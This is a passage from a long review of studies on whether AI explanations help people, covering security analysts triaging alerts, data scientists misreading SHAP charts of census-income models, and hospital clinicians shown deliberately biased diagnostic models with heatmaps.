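Roch and colleagues suggest, based on participants' comments, that these users apply their own criteria, and that showing them the model's boundary between blocking and allowing can create doubt. For example, a model might flag a domain because it is a week old and has a long, random-looking name. An analyst may know that cloud services routinely generate such names, and may care more about which computers contacted the domain and what they downloaded. Without the explanation, she might have assumed that the model used this better evidence. This account is plausible, but it rests on what participants said afterwards, and the experiment did not test it separately. These users also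 had cybersecurity knowledge but did not necessarily triage alerts for a living.

The result would surprise many buyers of these tools. The same group at ETH Zurich had earlier interviewed 27 security experts, most of them senior managers, for *Navigating Autonomy* (Roch, Sievers and colleagues, 2024). In those interviews, transparency strongly influenced how far the experts trusted an AI, and therefore how much they would let it do on its own.

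### The work of checking an explanation

Researchers at the University at Buffalo interviewed security professionals whose AI tools already filter and group alerts. Singh and Mulgund (2025) report twelve interviews in *How do Cybersecurity Professionals Calibrate Trust and Justification with AI Under Infobesity*. The University at Buffalo's *AI in cybersecurity shifts the burden from alerts to explanations*, an article that AI wrote and university staff edited, reports 32, with people in finance, health care, technology and other industries. The larger number may include later interviews, but neither account explains the difference. Both say that analysts see fewer alerts, but that each one comes with a lot of supporting material that somebody has to read and verify. Singh and Mulgund call this "explanation load".

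The material shown with an alert includes confidence scores, feature attributions and provenance trails, which are records of the data behind a conclusion. An analyst has to check each type differently. A confidence score of 92% means little until she knows how often the tool is right when it gives that score. To check a provenance trail, she has to open the logs it points to and confirm that they support the conclusion.

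Attributions can require more work from analysts than other explanations while giving them less information. Rastogi and colleagues give the example of a log entry that records a failed password for an invalid user, "admin", from the address 192.168.3.45. SHAP would give high scores to "invalid user", "admin" and the address, all of which the analyst can already read in the entry. The analyst still has to find out which machine has that address (it belongs to a range used only inside private networks), whether the machine has tried to log in elsewhere, and whether somebody simply mistyped a name. They propose a better explanation, which would report that there were repeated attempts on several machines, that this machine has no "admin" account, and that the activity matches a known attack campaign. That would be much more useful, but most of it is new evidence about the network, which a tool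 could show without explaining the model's reasoning.

Disagreeing with the AI creates more work for analysts. The organisations in the Buffalo interviews settled such conflicts through second opinions, dual approvals and escalation, and required formal documentation when someone overrode the AI. Analysts also considered whether a decision would stand up to regulators, lawyers or internal auditors. An explanation can make a decision easier to defend, but it can also make it harder, because an analyst who overrides a recommendation may later have to say why she rejected the reasons given for it.

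To do all this well, analysts need to know the organisation's network and understand what the scores mean. Seniority does not guarantee knowledge of the network. In the study by Moosmann and colleagues, the three best performers compared several log fields, checked them against the device database and searched for related events, while one participant with more than ten years in IT gave some of the weakest reasoning. These analysts were explaining their own decisions, but checking an AI's reasons requires much the same habits. Data scientists also misread attribution charts, so technical training does not ensure that analysts will understand the scores.

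Employers nevertheless seem to be giving much of this checking to their least experienced staff. Sivesind (2026), in *Why AI Is Actually Increasing the Cognitive Load on Cyber Teams*, writes that entry-level workers who once sifted raw logs now supervise models and validate their first outputs. Rastogi and colleagues worry that a tier 1 analyst may blindly trust an authoritative-looking explanation that she doesn't fully understand. They did not test this, but the worry is reasonable, since she has only a few minutes per alert and little experience of the network.

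### Evidence in favour of explanations

Rastogi and colleagues surveyed 248 security professionals, interviewed 24, and reached a more optimistic conclusion. They report that participants were consistently willing to accept AI outputs, even less accurate ones, when the explanation seemed relevant and backed by evidence. But participants only said they would do this. None of them decided real alerts in the study with both a more and a less accurate model, so it cannot show how often analysts would accept wrong advice. If they behaved as they said, an explanation that looks relevant could well increase overreliance.

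One interviewee reasoned that extra information that was 60% accurate could still save time almost 60% of the time. Any saving depends on how long the information takes to check. Suppose an alert takes ten minutes to investigate without an explanation. An analyst who checks the explanation first is finished if it is right, but still needs the full ten minutes if it is wrong. With 60% accuracy, the average is the checking time plus four minutes. A two-minute check reduces the average to six minutes, but an eight-minute check raises it to twelve. Skipping the check would save more time, but the analyst would then act on wrong information in four cases out of ten.

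The interviewees also wanted less explanation than designers tend to provide. They asked for a short summary, the key evidence and a next step, and rarely mentioned using detailed feature charts in real time. One reported ignoring lengthy explanations during triage. Rastogi and colleagues draw a curve in which trust rises with a moderate amount of detail and falls with too much, but they built it by coding interview statements for trust and complexity, so it is best read as a hypothesis. They also recruited through professional networks and referrals, and no interviewee had more than seven years' experience.

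In the same paper, analysts triaged ten alerts in a simulated centre, and adapting the explanations to the analyst's role cut the average time from 4.1 to 3.3 minutes. The paper doesn't give the number of participants, and the comparison group also saw explanations. It also counted trust as accurate when it matched the model's confidence, so an analyst who strongly trusted a wrong output would have scored well if the model's confidence was high.

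*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2025) makes a stronger case for explanations. This controlled study compared explanation styles for a security copilot, an AI assistant that recommends how to handle an alert. Twelve security analysts and twelve graduate students with a security background each classified 16 simulated alerts, four in each style, as real threats, benign anomalies or false positives.

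The written reasons were two or three sentences long. The "what if" style described changes that would have led to a different recommendation, such as the source address not being on a list of known threats. The combined style showed a confidence bar and let participants open the written reasons beneath it.

| Style | Correct | Seconds per alert | Workload (0–100) | Trust (0–100) | Changed their first judgment |
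|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 65% | 18.4 | 37.5 | 54.2 | 12% |
| Written reasons | 71% | 16.7 | 42.1 | 62.7 | 18% |
| "What if" | 78% | 21.2 | 58.3 | 71.4 | 19% |
| Confidence and reasons | 82% | 19.1 | 49.6 | 77.9 | 23% |

The study had no prediction-only condition, but the confidence display comes close, since it adds only a measure of certainty to the recommendation. Compared with that display, adding written reasons on request raised accuracy by 17 percentage points, a large gain, and increased the time per alert by less than a second.

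There are several reasons not to rely on this result. Rajhans does not report how often the copilot was right, or how often participants accepted its advice when it was right and when it was wrong. If it was nearly always right, explanations could have raised accuracy just by making people more likely to follow its advice. The trust scores are consistent with this possibility. Rajhans calls them "trust calibration", but they come from a questionnaire about how much people trusted the system and were not compared with its accuracy. Rajhans also observed that novices sometimes accepted the written reasons uncritically.

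The paper's F statistic, which compares the variation between styles with the random variation in people's scores, is also puzzling. Each style's accuracy is based on 96 judgments, and a single answer moved a participant's score for that style by 25 points. If the answers varied independently and at random, averages this far apart would give an F of about 3, just past the usual threshold for significance. Rajhans reports 18.4, which would require participants' scores to be remarkably uniform.

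The setting was also far from real triage. Participants could not search the logs in 20 seconds, so they were mostly judging what the screen showed them. Rajhans, who works for the security company Palo Alto Networks, calls the resulting design guidelines preliminary and asks for field studies. The domain-blocking experiment, which found no improvement, deserves more weight because it had almost six times as many participants.

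In *ContextBuddy*, Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025) tested an assistant that makes no recommendation. It picks out the data most relevant to an alert and shows SHAP evidence for and against each type of attack, and the user decides. Thirteen people who were not security analysts classified alerts 21.1% more accurately with its help and took 24% less time. Leaving out the recommendation may be an advantage because users can't follow it blindly. But the experiment did not separate the effect of selecting the data from the effect of explaining it. The selection alone could have produced the gain, given how much trouble analysts have finding the right facts. Experienced analysts who already know where to look might gain less.

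### Unchanged workload or added work?

Participants in the domain-blocking experiment did not feel that explanations added to their workload, while the professionals in the Buffalo interviews described explanations as a new burden. These findings are compatible because the experiment measured what explanations add to one task done with an AI, whereas the interviewees were comparing their current jobs with their jobs before AI tools arrived. That change also includes the work of checking the AI.

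For *Rethinking AI's Impact on Cybersecurity Roles* (2026), the professional body ISC2 surveyed 856 security professionals who use AI. According to Sivesind, 65% said they now spend more time deciding when to trust or act on AI recommendations, and 63% spend more time reviewing AI outputs. These figures show that AI creates checking work, but they too leave unclear how much of it comes from explanations. An analyst has to check an important recommendation whether or not it comes with an explanation, and a good explanation might even shorten the check.

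AI filtering also changes which alerts analysts see. Suppose a centre receives 80 easy alerts that take one minute each and 20 hard ones that take ten, or 280 minutes of work. If an AI handles the easy ones, 200 minutes remain, but the average alert takes 10 minutes instead of 2.8. Analysts would report fewer cases, each taking longer on average, even if the explanations took no time to read. If checking the explanations added more than four minutes to each hard alert, analysts would spend more time in total than they did without the AI.

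Accountability probably also explains part of the difference. An analyst may have to defend her decision months later, so she has good reason to read explanations that a volunteer in an experiment would skip. Half of the respondents to the ISC2 survey said that the human decision-maker is accountable when an AI mistake causes a security failure.

Perceived workload is also an imperfect measure of time spent. Fraud analysts took longer over each payment with some kinds of explanation, and people can work more slowly without feeling more burdened. In Rajhans's experiment, however, perceived workload rose from 37.5 with the confidence display to 58.3 with the "what if" explanations. The domain-blocking experiment found no extra workload, but that may not hold for explanations that take more effort to read. A working centre could measure how explanations affect handling time by hiding them on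 a random half of its alerts and recording all the time spent on each alert, including second opinions and paperwork.

### Is lower trust among experts a failure?

If a model blocks domains for reasons that an expert recognises as weak, she has learned something about where it will go wrong. She should then trust it less, even though a developer who wants analysts to adopt the tool will see the fall in trust as a failure. Some distrust of security AI is clearly warranted, since 89% of respondents to the ISC2 survey had seen AI recommendations lead to incorrect outcomes at their organisations.

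Analysts can also be wrong. A model may have found a pattern that works but that no analyst would have thought of, and the field study in the European centre showed that analysts' own reasons are not a reliable standard. Roch and colleagues note in their earlier paper that experts tend to be more averse to algorithmic advice than novices. Trust can also shift for reasons unrelated to accuracy. In the simulated security centres of *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defenses*, details such as an explanation's phrasing pushed analysts towards over-reliance or lasting scepticism.

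The unchanged performance in the domain-blocking experiment is consistent with two possibilities. Participants may have trusted the AI less but followed it anyway, as the paper's title suggests. Or their doubts may have changed their decisions in ways that cancelled out. For example, if explanations led people to reject four more of the AI's wrong recommendations and four more of its right ones, the number of correct decisions would stay the same, although the harm to the company might change.

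Comparing how often people accepted right and wrong advice, with and without explanations, would show whether they had become more discerning or only warier. Knowing how accurate participants had assumed the AI to be would also help. Lower trust would correct the view of someone who thought the AI was right 95% of the time when the true figure was 80%, but it would add to the error of someone who had guessed 70%.

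Repeating the experiment with a good model and a poor one would be a more direct test. Experts who use explanations well should lose trust only in the poor model. If they lost trust equally in both, the likely cause would be the explanations themselves, perhaps because any short list of reasons seems incomplete to someone who knows the subject.

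## Data scientists reading feature-attribution charts

Security analysts' trouble with explanations could come partly from a lack of statistical training. Data scientists build and test models for a living, so they should find a SHAP chart easiest to read. If they misread it, we should not expect a doctor or a fraud analyst to do better without help.

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company about common problems in their work. They then built those problems into a public dataset and watched eleven data scientists examine a model trained on it. Finally, they surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience about the same data.

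The records come from the 1994 US census, and the models predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Five of the eleven participants used SHAP to explain a model made of many decision trees. The other six used a generalised additive model, an inherently interpretable model that scores each feature separately and adds up the scores. Both models were right on about 90% of test cases.

### Six problems to find

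| Problem | Participants who noticed it (of 11) |
|---|---|
| Missing ages filled in with the average, 38 | 4 |
| Three different names for federal employment | 1 |
| Education included twice, as two features | 3 |
| Working hours grouped into arbitrary bands | 3 |
| A model trained on 1994 data, proposed for use today | 10 |
| Too few examples to show how to improve the model | 8 |

Participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems on average, even though any mention of confusion, suspicion or a need for more testing counted, and the questions pointed to the affected features. The two problems that most people noticed hardly required a chart, since incomes and jobs have obviously changed since 1994. On the four problems in the data itself, participants scored 11 out of a possible 44 in total. Yet they rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

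Nobody in the study worked without a tool, so we can't tell whether the charts helped. Without them, participants might have noticed even less.

### The spike at age 38

Data scientists often fill in a missing value with the average. To imitate this, Kaur and colleagues changed the recorded age to 38 for a tenth of the people who earned more than $50,000.

Suppose the data cover 10,000 people, of whom 2,500 are high earners, and that each age around 38 has 250 people, 75 of them (30%) high earners. The change moves about 240 high earners from other ages to 38. That age now has about 490 people, about 315 of them (64%) high earners. Each neighbouring age loses a few high earners, so its share falls to about 28%. A model trained on these data learns that people aged exactly 38 are more than twice as likely to have a high income as people slightly older or younger.

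The chart for age shows age along the bottom and, up the side, a score for how far that age pushes the prediction up or down. The score is in log-odds, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of a high income. If only age mattered, the score would be about 1.5 higher at 38 than at 37 or 39, a difference that appears on the chart as a sharp spike.

The chart describes the model correctly, but people's incomes don't jump at 38 and fall back at 39, so a careful reader would suspect the data. If they counted the people of each age, they would find about twice as many at 38 as at 37 or 39.

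One participant instead wrote that the chart clearly showed age 38 had the highest positive influence on income, which "makes sense". Another ran a statistical test on the dataset, found that the result matched SHAP's and reported complete confidence. The test used the same altered ages, so its result was almost certain to match. Both participants mistook a fact about the model for a fact about people. The explanation was already accurate, so a more accurate explanation method would not have prevented this mistake.

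### Reasons for deploying a flawed model

Only 5.6% of survey respondents accurately described what the scores meant on charts of a single prediction, and only 1.9% did so for charts of a single feature. About half misunderstood the scores altogether, often mistaking them for the model's predictions or for people's actual incomes.

Around half of the respondents saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. Compared with respondents who saw the correct charts, they were less confident that the model was reasonable but rated it no less ready for deployment.

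About two-thirds of respondents rated the model favourably for deployment. Most of them relied on intuition from past projects, such as a sense that the performance figures looked good. Good test results are worth checking for, but they can't reveal a fault that is also in the test data. Some respondents said they would ask a customer to trust their judgment.

Other respondents invented explanations to fit the charts. One argued that the model was right to expect widowed people to earn more, because they are more likely to inherit assets. Respondents who objected to deployment tended to use the charts as the designers intended, as a reason to investigate further. One asked what was happening with the 37- and 38-year-olds.

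### Predicting what the model will do

Forward simulation, in which people predict the model's output, tests understanding more broadly than asking them to describe a chart's axis. But showing them the explanation of the same case can reveal the answer, since a LIME explanation includes the predicted probability.

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, designed a stricter test in which participants studied 16 cases with the model's outputs, then predicted its outputs for new cases. They then studied the same 16 cases with explanations added and predicted the outputs for the new cases again. The model was wrong on half of the cases, so participants could not succeed by guessing the true answer. In a second test, called counterfactual simulation, participants saw a case, the model's output and an explanation, and predicted the output for an altered version of the case.

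The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one computer science or statistics course. They worked with film reviews and with income data from the same census source Kaur and colleagues used. Besides LIME, the explanations included Anchor, which gives a rule that nearly guarantees the prediction; a prototype method, which shows the most similar training example; and a decision-boundary method, which shows small edits that would reverse the prediction. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after participants saw the explanations.

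| Explanation | New cases (69.7% correct before) | Altered cases (63.1% correct before) |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Decision boundary | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| All four combined | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Hase and Bansal found that no method significantly improved forward simulation. On altered cases, only the prototype method produced a significant gain, of 9.5 points. When they pooled the two tests, LIME also produced a significant gain of 11.3 points on the income data, but only 1.0 point on film reviews.

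Even these gains are uncertain. The analysis made 20 comparisons, and at the usual threshold one in 20 would look significant by chance. No group studied the 16 cases twice without explanations, so practice may account for part of any gain. The prototype method is also not really post-hoc, because the prototypes are part of the model that makes the prediction. But the margins of error were around 10 points, so the study could have missed a useful benefit.

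In one failure, the model classified a review as positive, and Anchor identified the word "bittersweet" as the reason. The altered review replaced that word with "teary", so Anchor's rule no longer applied and participants had no way to tell what the model would do. An explanation can be sufficient for one output without helping people predict the outputs for similar inputs.

### Predictions, preferences and decisions

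Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether results from a prediction task carry over to decisions. Lay people recruited online looked at photographs of meals and judged whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients. A simulated AI was right on 18 of the 24 meals. It explained its answers with either four photographs of similar meals or a list of the ingredients it had recognised.

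In one experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answer. In the other, 102 people made the decision themselves, some with no AI, some with only its answer and some with its answer and explanations.

| Measure | Similar meals | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| AI's answer predicted correctly | 64% | 64% |
| Preferred by people predicting | 62% | 38% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
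| Correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Preferred by people deciding | 37% | 63% |

In the prediction task, accuracy did not differ between explanations that listed ingredients and those that showed similar meals. In the decision task, people accepted 52% of the AI's wrong answers when they saw ingredient lists and 37% when they saw similar meals, yet they preferred the ingredient lists. A designer who relied on either the prediction scores or the decision-makers' preferences would have missed that people accepted fewer wrong answers with similar meals. Hase and Bansal also found no evidence that participants did better with explanations they rated highly.

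Buçinca and colleagues think people put more effort into explanations when predicting the AI's answer than when making a decision, because only the prediction requires them to study the explanation.

Their experiment also contains evidence that explanations help. People were right 68% of the time when they saw only the AI's answer and 74% when they also saw an explanation, although they would have scored 75% by accepting every answer. Without the AI, they scored only 46%, so they had little knowledge they could use to correct it. Experts might benefit more from the same explanations, or might need them less.

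### Known and unknown cues

Data scientists also use explanations to check whether a model relies on spurious cues, such as the word "Posting" in the newsgroup classifier. These cues correlate with the right answer in the training data but have no real connection to it.

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020), 54 people acted as quality testers for a company selling a dog-breed classifier. They saw photographs, the model's predictions and heatmaps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale. The median ratings with three heatmap methods were 4, 4 and 3 for a sound model, and 2, 2 and 3 for one that relied on the background. Most participants noticed that the background-reliant model's heatmaps did not highlight what they expected, but some recommended it anyway. Participants firmly rejected a model trained on wrong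 labels, mainly because its predictions were visibly wrong.

These heatmaps could at least show the background. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) examined what happens when the user does not know which cue to look for. In one test, they added a hospital's tag to the hand X-rays of all children in the pre-puberty group, and the model learned to recognise the group by the tag. An engineer who suspects the tag can check whether the heatmap marks it on a tagged X-ray, but one who suspects nothing may look only at untagged X-rays, whose heatmaps cannot reveal the model's reliance on the tag.

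The heatmaps tended to highlight the tag even when the model did not rely on it, so a highlighted tag did not prove that the model was using it. When the cue was a blurred background, the heatmaps were unreliable even for someone who knew about the blur.

Adebayo and colleagues then gave 200 people a similar task with dog breeds and told half the groups about possible spurious cues. About half the participants had trained a model before. Participants saw heatmaps, the training examples that most influenced the prediction, or concept scores, which measure how much the model depends on a concept someone chose to test. A control group saw only predictions. The table gives the median willingness to recommend the model, from 1 to 5.

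| Participants saw | Not told, sound model | Not told, flawed model | Told, sound model | Told, flawed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no method worked for people who did not know about the cue, and that only concept scores worked for those who did. That is fair if working means rejecting the flawed model. But explanations look better when compared with predictions alone. Uninformed people who saw only predictions rated the flawed model as highly as the sound one, while those who saw heatmaps or concept scores rated the flawed model a point lower, at a neutral 3. These explanations raised some doubt, though probably not enough to stop a release. Influential examples left people equally unsure about both models.

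A reply, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), argues that some post-hoc explanations may reveal unknown cues after all. The 2022 measurements are consistent with this. On X-rays without the tag, three of the four heatmap methods produced only weakly similar maps for the flawed and sound models. A program that compares two models could use that difference, but an engineer usually has one model and doesn't know what its heatmap should look like.

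### Newer studies of debugging and auditing

Some newer tools let users test a suspicion about a model by changing it. Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026), in *From Attribution to Action*, gave eight machine-learning researchers and engineers an image model with two known flaws. Text written on an object could override the object's appearance in the model's predictions, and replacing a man with a woman in a picture shifted the model's job predictions towards lower-status ones. Participants first saw which internal components had contributed to a prediction and what kinds of image activated them. They could then turn a component up or down and watch the prediction change.

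Seven of the eight participants recognised the first flaw, all recognised the second, and all corrected the predictions. Before using the controls, two expressed strong trust because the explanations looked plausible. Afterwards, six based their trust on how the model had responded. Testing a component this way is a better habit than accepting a chart because it makes sense.

However, the flaws were easy to spot because participants saw the correct label beside each image and the misleading text was visible in the picture. One participant corrected the first flaw on the fourth attempt without ever working out what it was. Labarta and colleagues had no comparison group without explanations, and they caution against expecting similar success with subtler flaws. Only one participant understood what the control did to a component, a problem similar to the misread axes in the 2020 study.

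In *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), people looking for faults in an AI agent also did better with an interactive tool that let them search for particular behaviour than with a fixed video of highlights. Six of the eight people with the search tool revised their first guess about the fault. Both groups had explanations, so the result supports one kind of explanation over another. Simply adding charts seems less promising. In *AnomalyExplainer* (2025), seven of 13 mostly technical users either did not use the visualisation tools or did not find them useful, while ten found the accompanying chatbot easy to use.

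An AI system can also search for a model's flaws. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) planted one flaw in each of 24 models that predict outcomes after a stroke. Each flaw was an underestimated risk for some group of patients, a reversed risk factor or an implausible jump in risk. The language model GPT-6 Astra audited each model three times by sending it invented patients and studying its predictions. It found the flaw in 69 of 72 audits and listed it first in 68.

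The auditor also reported many other problems. Of the reports that a program could check, 60% failed. Most of these described real but small effects, but 15% of all checkable reports described something the program could not find in the model. Models with no planted flaw received an average of 17.3 complaints per audit. The instructions named the three kinds of problem to look for, so the auditor knew more than the uninformed participants in 2022. A script written for this task found all 24 flaws using the same kind of queries.

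The tools have improved since 2020, but these newer studies don't overturn the earlier findings about people, because Labarta and colleagues tested people on conspicuous flaws and Liu and Yang didn't test people. A harder test would give engineers a model with an unannounced flaw that can't be seen in any single case, then compare engineers who have the tools with those who have only the model's predictions.

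### Would training or better charts help?

People may misread a chart because of its design or because they are poorly prepared to read it, and there is some evidence for both. In the survey by Kaur and colleagues, people read the additive model's charts more accurately than SHAP's, with more confidence and less mental effort. Design probably explains some of this difference, although the charts also described different models. Respondents with more machine-learning experience read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model.

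Experience is not the same as training, and people who stay in the field may differ from those who leave. All participants had a standard tutorial, but most still could not explain the scores. One respondent with four years' experience saw no signs of a problem in the scrambled charts.

*From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021) reports a better result with a different tool. Most of the ten practitioners used it successfully to answer questions about a model, despite struggling with background concepts such as the probability of an outcome before seeing any evidence. The paper recommends well-designed tutorials even for experienced practitioners, but it did not compare practitioners who had a tutorial with those who did not.

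Training could teach people what a SHAP value is, which should prevent some of the errors in the survey. Investigating the spike at age 38 instead requires the habit of asking why a model would learn such a pattern. Making a prediction before opening the chart might encourage that habit. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Green and Chen in which people did best when they made a preliminary decision before seeing the system's recommendation. A data scientist could first sketch how she expects income to vary with age, and a spike at 38 would then contradict her prediction.

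## Hospital clinicians shown a deliberately biased model

Unlike data scientists, hospital doctors have little time to look for a model's flaws. The US Food and Drug Administration, which oversees medical AI software, has still asked developers to make a model's logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. This review would be most useful for catching systematic bias, where a model is wrong about a whole group of patients. For example, if doctors have underdiagnosed heart failure in women, a model trained on their records could underestimate women's risk.

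In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this safeguard by building models with known biases and showing them to 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states.

### How the bias worked

Each clinician read nine vignettes, which were written cases of patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure. Each vignette gave the patient's symptoms, physical examination, laboratory results and chest X-ray. The clinician judged separately how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD, a lasting narrowing of the airways) had each contributed, since a patient could have several of these conditions or none.

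The first two vignettes established a baseline without AI. In the next six, an AI model scored each diagnosis from 0 to 100. Three used a standard model, trained to be reasonably accurate, and three used a biased one. The ninth included advice from a hypothetical colleague. The researchers randomly assigned 231 clinicians to see only the scores and 226 to see the scores with heatmaps, so the trial has the prediction-only condition that the Prescience study lacked.

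Each clinician met one of three biases, which trials.co's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, a copy of the trial's registration, sets out:

- The model always gave patients aged 80 or older a high score for pneumonia.
- It always gave patients with a body mass index of 30 or more a high score for heart failure.
- It always gave a high score for COPD when the researchers had applied a particular image filter to the X-ray.

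The scores for the other two diagnoses came from the standard model, and clinicians did not know which kind of model they were seeing.

The explanations were Grad-CAM heatmaps laid over the X-ray, shown whenever a score was above 50. In the University of Michigan's example from the standard model, the heatmap highlights part of the lung of a patient with pneumonia. To create the pneumonia bias, the researchers trained a model to predict age and presented it to clinicians as a predictor of pneumonia. Its heatmap highlighted the bones, whose density falls with age. Jabbour said in The Hospitalist that the team meant these heatmaps to be obvious and expected clinicians to notice something was wrong.

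### Accuracy in each condition

| What clinicians saw | Correct judgments | Change from baseline, in points | 95% interval for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% | – | – |
| Standard model, scores only | 75.9% | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard model with heatmaps | 77.4% | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model, scores only | 61.7% | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with heatmaps | 63.9% | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

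The baseline accuracy has an interval from 68.3% to 77.8%. With the biased model, clinicians who saw heatmaps were 2.3 percentage points more accurate than those who saw only the scores (the rounded figures in the table differ by 2.2). This recovers about a fifth of the lost accuracy, but the difference was not statistically significant. Its interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the heatmaps may have slightly reduced accuracy or may have restored nearly two-thirds of what was lost to the bias. The trial rules out a full recovery, but it does not show that heatmaps have no effect.

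The results also show no sign that heatmaps did harm. Afroogh and colleagues cite the 9.1-point loss of accuracy in a passage on the counterproductive effects of transparency, but that figure compares biased advice plus heatmaps with no AI. Clinicians who got the same biased advice without heatmaps lost 11.3 points, so the loss came from the advice. With the standard model, the group with heatmaps also did better, by 1.5 points, but the two intervals overlap so much that this is only weak evidence of a benefit. If heatmaps had simply made clinicians more likely to follow the model's advice, we would expect accuracy with the biased model to be lower with heatmaps than without them, and it was not.

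The averages can also be used to estimate how much biased advice a hospital could tolerate before the AI did more harm than good. With scores alone, the AI raised clinicians' accuracy by 2.9 points when it was sound and lowered it by 11.3 when it was biased, so the threshold is about 20% of all advice (2.9 divided by 14.2). With heatmaps, it is about 33%. These figures are rough because the underlying estimates are uncertain, but they show why even a small benefit from explanations would be worth having.

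The researchers registered the trial more than eight months after it ended, so the registration cannot prove that they chose their measures in advance. Selective reporting is less of a concern than usual, though, because they reported a result that went against their registered hypothesis that heatmaps would partly restore accuracy.

### False alarms and missed disease

Most of the loss in accuracy with the biased model came from lower specificity, the share of patients without a disease whom clinicians correctly judge not to have it. This follows from the study design, in which all three biases produced high scores. The likely harm is unnecessary treatment, such as antibiotics for an 80-year-old who has heart failure but not pneumonia.

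Many real biases instead make a model underestimate disease. A model that underestimated heart failure in women would give them low scores, and this trial showed no heatmap with low scores. Clinicians would therefore have nothing to inspect when the model missed disease. Developers could show heatmaps for low scores too, but it's unclear how a heatmap should show the reasons for finding no disease.

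Some biases would also not show up in a heatmap of the X-ray. Hospital models often use recorded age, sex and laboratory results along with the image. If a model relied on recorded age, it could diagnose pneumonia in every elderly patient while the heatmap looked normal.

### Why clinicians accepted the advice

According to AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, 66.7% of participants did not know that AI could be systematically biased by patients' demographics, and only 31.6% had used clinical decision support before. A clinician who assumes the model is sound may dismiss a bright patch on the collarbone as a quirk of the display.

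This is the best-measured of the possible reasons, but the trial did not test whether it caused the failure. To test that, the researchers would have had to warn a random half of the clinicians about bias. The average could also hide a larger benefit to some clinicians. If heatmaps improved results by 7 points for only the third who knew about bias, the whole group would improve by about 2.3 points, which is what the trial found. But a small benefit to everyone, or chance, could produce the same average.

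A heatmap also leaves the hardest part of the reasoning to the clinician. She has to notice that the highlighted patch lies on bone, think of bone density, connect density with age, and suspect that the model is treating age as if it were pneumonia. Even then she might not reject the score, since pneumonia is common in old people. Jabbour similarly told the University of Michigan that clinicians must understand both the explanation and what it communicates. The registered outcomes were diagnostic and treatment accuracy, with no test of whether clinicians understood the heatmaps. The trial therefore can't distinguish clinicians who never noticed that bone was highlighted from those who noticed but thought it unimportant.

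The vignettes gave clinicians little reason or opportunity to investigate. A systematic bias is a pattern across patients, but each clinician saw only three vignettes from the biased model. Across the six AI vignettes, 15 of the 18 scores came from the standard model, so most of the scores encouraged clinicians to trust the AI. In a hospital, a doctor might notice after a month that the software finds pneumonia in everyone over 80. She could also examine the patient again or ask a radiologist.

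However, real work might make the problem worse. In an editorial accompanying the trial, quoted by AuntMinnie, Khera and colleagues warned that time pressure would probably compound errors from automation bias. The trial did not vary time pressure or the number of cases, so it gives no evidence about which effect is larger. The participants were also younger than average, with a median age of 34, and the researchers acknowledge that clinicians in other roles might understand the heatmaps better. Radiologists, who look at X-rays all day, are an obvious example.

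### What a heatmap can reveal to a clinician

Before this trial, *Deep neural network or dermatologist?* (2019) found that a skin-cancer model relied on the dark corners of photographs. It suggested that a heatmap highlighting a clinically irrelevant region could be a sign to ignore the prediction, but cautioned that one highlighting the lesion would not prove that the model had learned anything clinically meaningful.

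This only works if misplaced heatmaps are more common when the model is wrong. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) tested this without clinicians in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* They trained two image models on X-rays from one American hospital, then tested them there, at Stanford, and at two hospitals in Hanoi. For each finding a model reported, they measured how strongly the heatmap concentrated on the chest, then checked whether correct findings tended to have better-placed maps.

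In general, the placement of the maps did not help separate right findings from wrong ones. For the convolutional network, the kind of model Grad-CAM was designed for, placement did no better than chance at the training hospital (an AUC of 0.48, where guessing scores 0.5). The model's confidence, measured as the distance between its score and the cut-off for reporting a finding, scored 0.65. In Hanoi, placement was somewhat informative, with an AUC of 0.62, but confidence scored 0.69. Adding placement to confidence never improved error detection by more than 0.011.

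In Hanoi, 56.6% of the findings that the convolutional network reported were wrong. If a hospital kept only the half with the highest confidence, 42.1% of those would be wrong, compared with 50.3% if it kept the half with the best-placed heatmaps.

Heatmaps sometimes highlight the wrong area even when the model is right. For about 31% of the findings that the convolutional network correctly reported in the Stanford X-rays, the hottest point fell outside the area that radiologists had outlined. A clinician who rejected every prediction with a misplaced hot spot would reject those correct findings too. She would therefore have reason to tolerate odd heatmaps, and might then overlook one that highlighted the bones.

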